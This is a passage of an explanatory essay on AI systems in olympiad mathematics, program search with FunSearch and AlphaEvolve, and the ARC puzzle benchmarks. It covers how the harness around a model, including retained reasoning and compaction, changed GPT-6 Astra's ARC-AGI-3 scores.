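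The programmer Simon Willison found the 2025 result much more impressive than the 2024 one, because a single model worked within the time limit and nobody had to translate the problems. The 2025 result is strong evidence that olympiad mathematics doesn't require a hand-built language or deduction engine. But the models still had help from people. DeepMind had trained Gemini on material about proving theorems and given it a collection of good solutions and some general hints about IMO problems. Neither company published how much computation its model used, so we can't tell from the scores which approach used less.

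Purpose-built systems kept some advantages. The heuristic geometry solver that reached 28 out of 30 also solved the 2024 and 2025 IMO geometry problems within 20 seconds each. Lean verifies each step of a proof written in it, whereas someone has to read an ordinary proof to check it.

General models can also benefit from a procedure designed for mathematics. Google DeepMind (2026) reported that Deep Think scored up to 90% on a demanding set of olympiad-style proofs when given more computation to answer. Aletheia, a research agent built on Deep Think that checks and revises its own proofs, produced higher-quality results with less computation.

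### Searching for programs

Language models can also search for undiscovered mathematical objects, such as new cap sets. The card game Set illustrates the idea. Every card has four features, each with three possible values, and players look for three cards that, on each feature, are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no such trio. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be when the cards have more features.

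With eight features, a brute-force search would have to consider around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities, a number with more than 760 digits. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used a system called FunSearch to look for a short program that builds a cap set. People wrote the code that adds cards in order of priority, skipping any that would complete a trio, and the code that checks the result and counts the cards. The language model wrote only the function that sets the priorities.

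FunSearch shows the model two earlier versions of this function, ordered by score, and the model writes a third. Software runs the new version and discards it if it fails. Otherwise FunSearch stores it with its score and may use it in a later prompt, favoring short functions that score well. FunSearch keeps the programs in several separate groups so that they don't all become alike. Every four hours it empties the worst half of the groups and restarts each with a good program from one of the remaining groups.

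One program produced a cap set of 512 cards, larger than any previously known for eight features. Only four of 140 runs found a set of that size.

On a related problem, FunSearch produced a program that treated certain groups of features in the same way. The researchers noticed this symmetry and restricted the next search to solutions that had it. This made larger cases feasible and led to a better result. In Bennett and Dietterich's terms, the search found a piece of domain structure, and people then moved it into the generator.

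Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the method to longer programs and stronger models.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | A small language model trained on code | Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro |
| What it can change | One function of up to 20 lines | Files with hundreds of lines |
| Who tests | An evaluation program supplied by the user | The same, but it can run for hours on many machines |
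| What it keeps | Working programs and their scores | Programs, scores and other feedback |
| Samples needed | Millions | Thousands |

On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. One of its programs speeds up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini, which cut total training time by 1%.

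AlphaEvolve and FunSearch both depend on an automatic test. Novikov and colleagues excluded tasks that require manual experiments from AlphaEvolve's scope, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought FunSearch unsuited to proving theorems because they saw no good way to score a partly successful proof. AlphaProof can tackle theorem proving because its network learns to estimate how much of a proof remains.

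### What the evolutionary loop adds

Besides testing the programs the model proposes, these systems feed selected earlier programs back to it. To measure the value of this loop, Novikov and colleagues removed it in some runs by giving the model the same starting program every time. In other runs they used only a small model. They compared these versions on matrix multiplication, and tested the loop again on the kissing number problem, which asks how many balls can touch another ball of the same size at once. Removing the loop or weakening the model made the results clearly worse.

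*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same kind, and its results also support the loop. On one problem about packing circles into a square, a simpler evolutionary method needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full system. On another, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found much less benefit in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They chose nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems and spent $20 per method on each. In the simplest method, they asked a language model for many independent programs and kept the best. In a slightly more elaborate one, they showed the model a random selection of its earlier programs that had run without errors. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system.

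Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the version with earlier programs did so on six. That version also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four problems, probably with a smaller budget. It gives the model feedback but doesn't select programs by score, so selection apparently adds little on many of these problems. But Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, and its results can vary from run to run.

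The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Novikov and colleagues measured the loop's value on problems including the kissing number problem, where the simple methods did worst. In 11 dimensions, the simple methods found arrangements of 438 balls, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. ShinkaEvolve, which also uses a loop, reached only 402, so a loop alone was not enough. AlphaEvolve's larger budget and more detailed instructions may also have mattered.

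Gideoni and colleagues found that how people pose a problem can matter much more than the search method. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods they tested found the same value. When they restated the problem so that the search covered a wider class of functions, every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. On another problem, ShinkaEvolve found a known circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in the prompt and in one of three without them.

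*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) similarly describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. But a system can gather some of the missing knowledge itself. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports limited progress when the language model relied only on its existing knowledge, and more when the system could search the research literature.

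A general model has replaced much of what designers of evolutionary programs used to write by hand, such as rules for producing sensible changes to code. People still choose the problem, define the space of solutions and write the test.

### From hand-written operations to general models

Chollet designed his ARC puzzles to be hard to solve with memorised skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and then apply it to a new grid. Different puzzles use different rules, so remembering earlier answers helps little.

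Johan Wind won the first large contest, in 2020, with a program that solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. He wrote dozens of grid operations by hand, such as cropping, recolouring and filling holes, and the program searched for combinations that reproduced the examples. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with their length, and 100 operations can form 100 million sequences of four. The search also fails if a puzzle needs an operation that nobody has written.

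In 2025 researchers showed that very small networks could solve some of these puzzles without hand-written operations. The Tiny Recursive Model, by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung, has about 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer. She reported that it scored 45% on the original puzzles and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder version from 2025. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is solving, solved about 20% of one set of the original puzzles.

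Both networks are specialised and can only do ARC puzzles. They also benefit from human knowledge about the puzzles, such as the fact that rotating a grid or swapping its colours usually doesn't change the underlying rule. They are good evidence that a specialised learner can be tiny, but their scores on ARC-AGI-2 remained low.

In May 2025 OpenAI's general model o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By early 2026 Johan Land's purpose-built system had reached 72.9%, at about $39 per puzzle. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 many times, using several approaches, and combined the answers. GPT-5.2 alone solved just over half of the puzzles, so the system around it made a large difference.

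That lead was short-lived. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at about $14 per puzzle. OpenAI reports a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. Both models achieved these scores without Land's procedure or Wind's operations, although their developers may have trained them on similar puzzles.

### What changed the ARC-AGI-3 score

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaces the fixed puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Players must discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and the score depends partly on how many actions a player takes compared with people. Early results were very low, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

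Part of the difficulty came from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model had done badly. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but the harness dropped the oldest of these once the record became too long.

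OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

The same two features account for the widely reported difference between GPT-6 Astra's scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between actions and compacts long histories. Both sets of results below are from the same hidden games, and each cost is for a whole run.

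| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. Better memory also lowered the cost, because the model didn't have to keep working out the same things. Human testers cost even less. ARC Prize paid them about $12.78 per game before bonuses, so the 99.9% run cost as much as roughly 1,470 human attempts.

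Retained reasoning and compaction are general memory management rather than domain structure. They contain no information about mazes, switches or any other part of the games, and OpenAI also uses them in ChatGPT and its programming assistant, Codex. They therefore don't support the view that people must supply knowledge of each task, but they show that a model's ability can depend heavily on ordinary engineering outside its weights.

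ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which conditions are fair. ARC Prize wants the same simple interface for every company's model, and thinks a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. According to The Decoder, it defended its settings by saying they keep comparisons fair. OpenAI replies that its models learned to work with their earlier reasoning available, and that customers use them that way. The Standard harness is a better test of whether a model can keep good notes, but results with the adapter give a better idea of what the product can do. ARC Prize now reports results from both.

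In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games from little practice. But Chollet's definition of intelligence also takes into account what the model had learned before it started, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra's score makes it a general intelligence.

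### Whether people will still need to build harnesses

Models have improved greatly without hand-built harnesses, which is one reason to expect such harnesses to become unnecessary. In the Standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 0.43% to 7.8% and then 62.7%. On ARC-AGI-2, newer general models soon passed Land's elaborate system. Extra machinery can even hurt performance. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes a winning entry whose best run had all its additional machinery switched off.

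But even the strongest model gained 37 points from a better harness, and weaker models may gain more. According to its developers, Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, has a harness that raised Anthropic's Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. The importance of this result depends on whether they adapted anything to these games. If the harness is as general as they suggest, a good harness can make up for much of the difference between two models.

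These arguments often concern different kinds of harness. Land's system was a procedure for solving one family of puzzles, and stronger models made it unnecessary. A memory that keeps earlier reasoning is useful for almost any long task, and even a better model can't use information the harness has deleted.

Models have also begun to build the specialised parts themselves. ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra began with a route-finding program, then added one for combat and another for predicting how patrols would move. It checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Astra wrote search programs for each game after it had started playing, whereas Wind had to write his grid operations before the contest.

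Something similar is happening in program search. The University of Virginia course page *Coding Agents* describes a system that NVIDIA introduced in March 2026. In AlphaEvolve, the model proposes a change in a single step and the surrounding software tests it. NVIDIA's system uses a coding agent for that step, and the agent can test its own changes, read documentation and try several ideas before submitting one. People still supply the scoring program and a collection of knowledge about the subject.

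Developers may keep a good harness even when a model can manage without it. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, the adapter used about half as many tokens. Across all runs, it was more than three times as fast.
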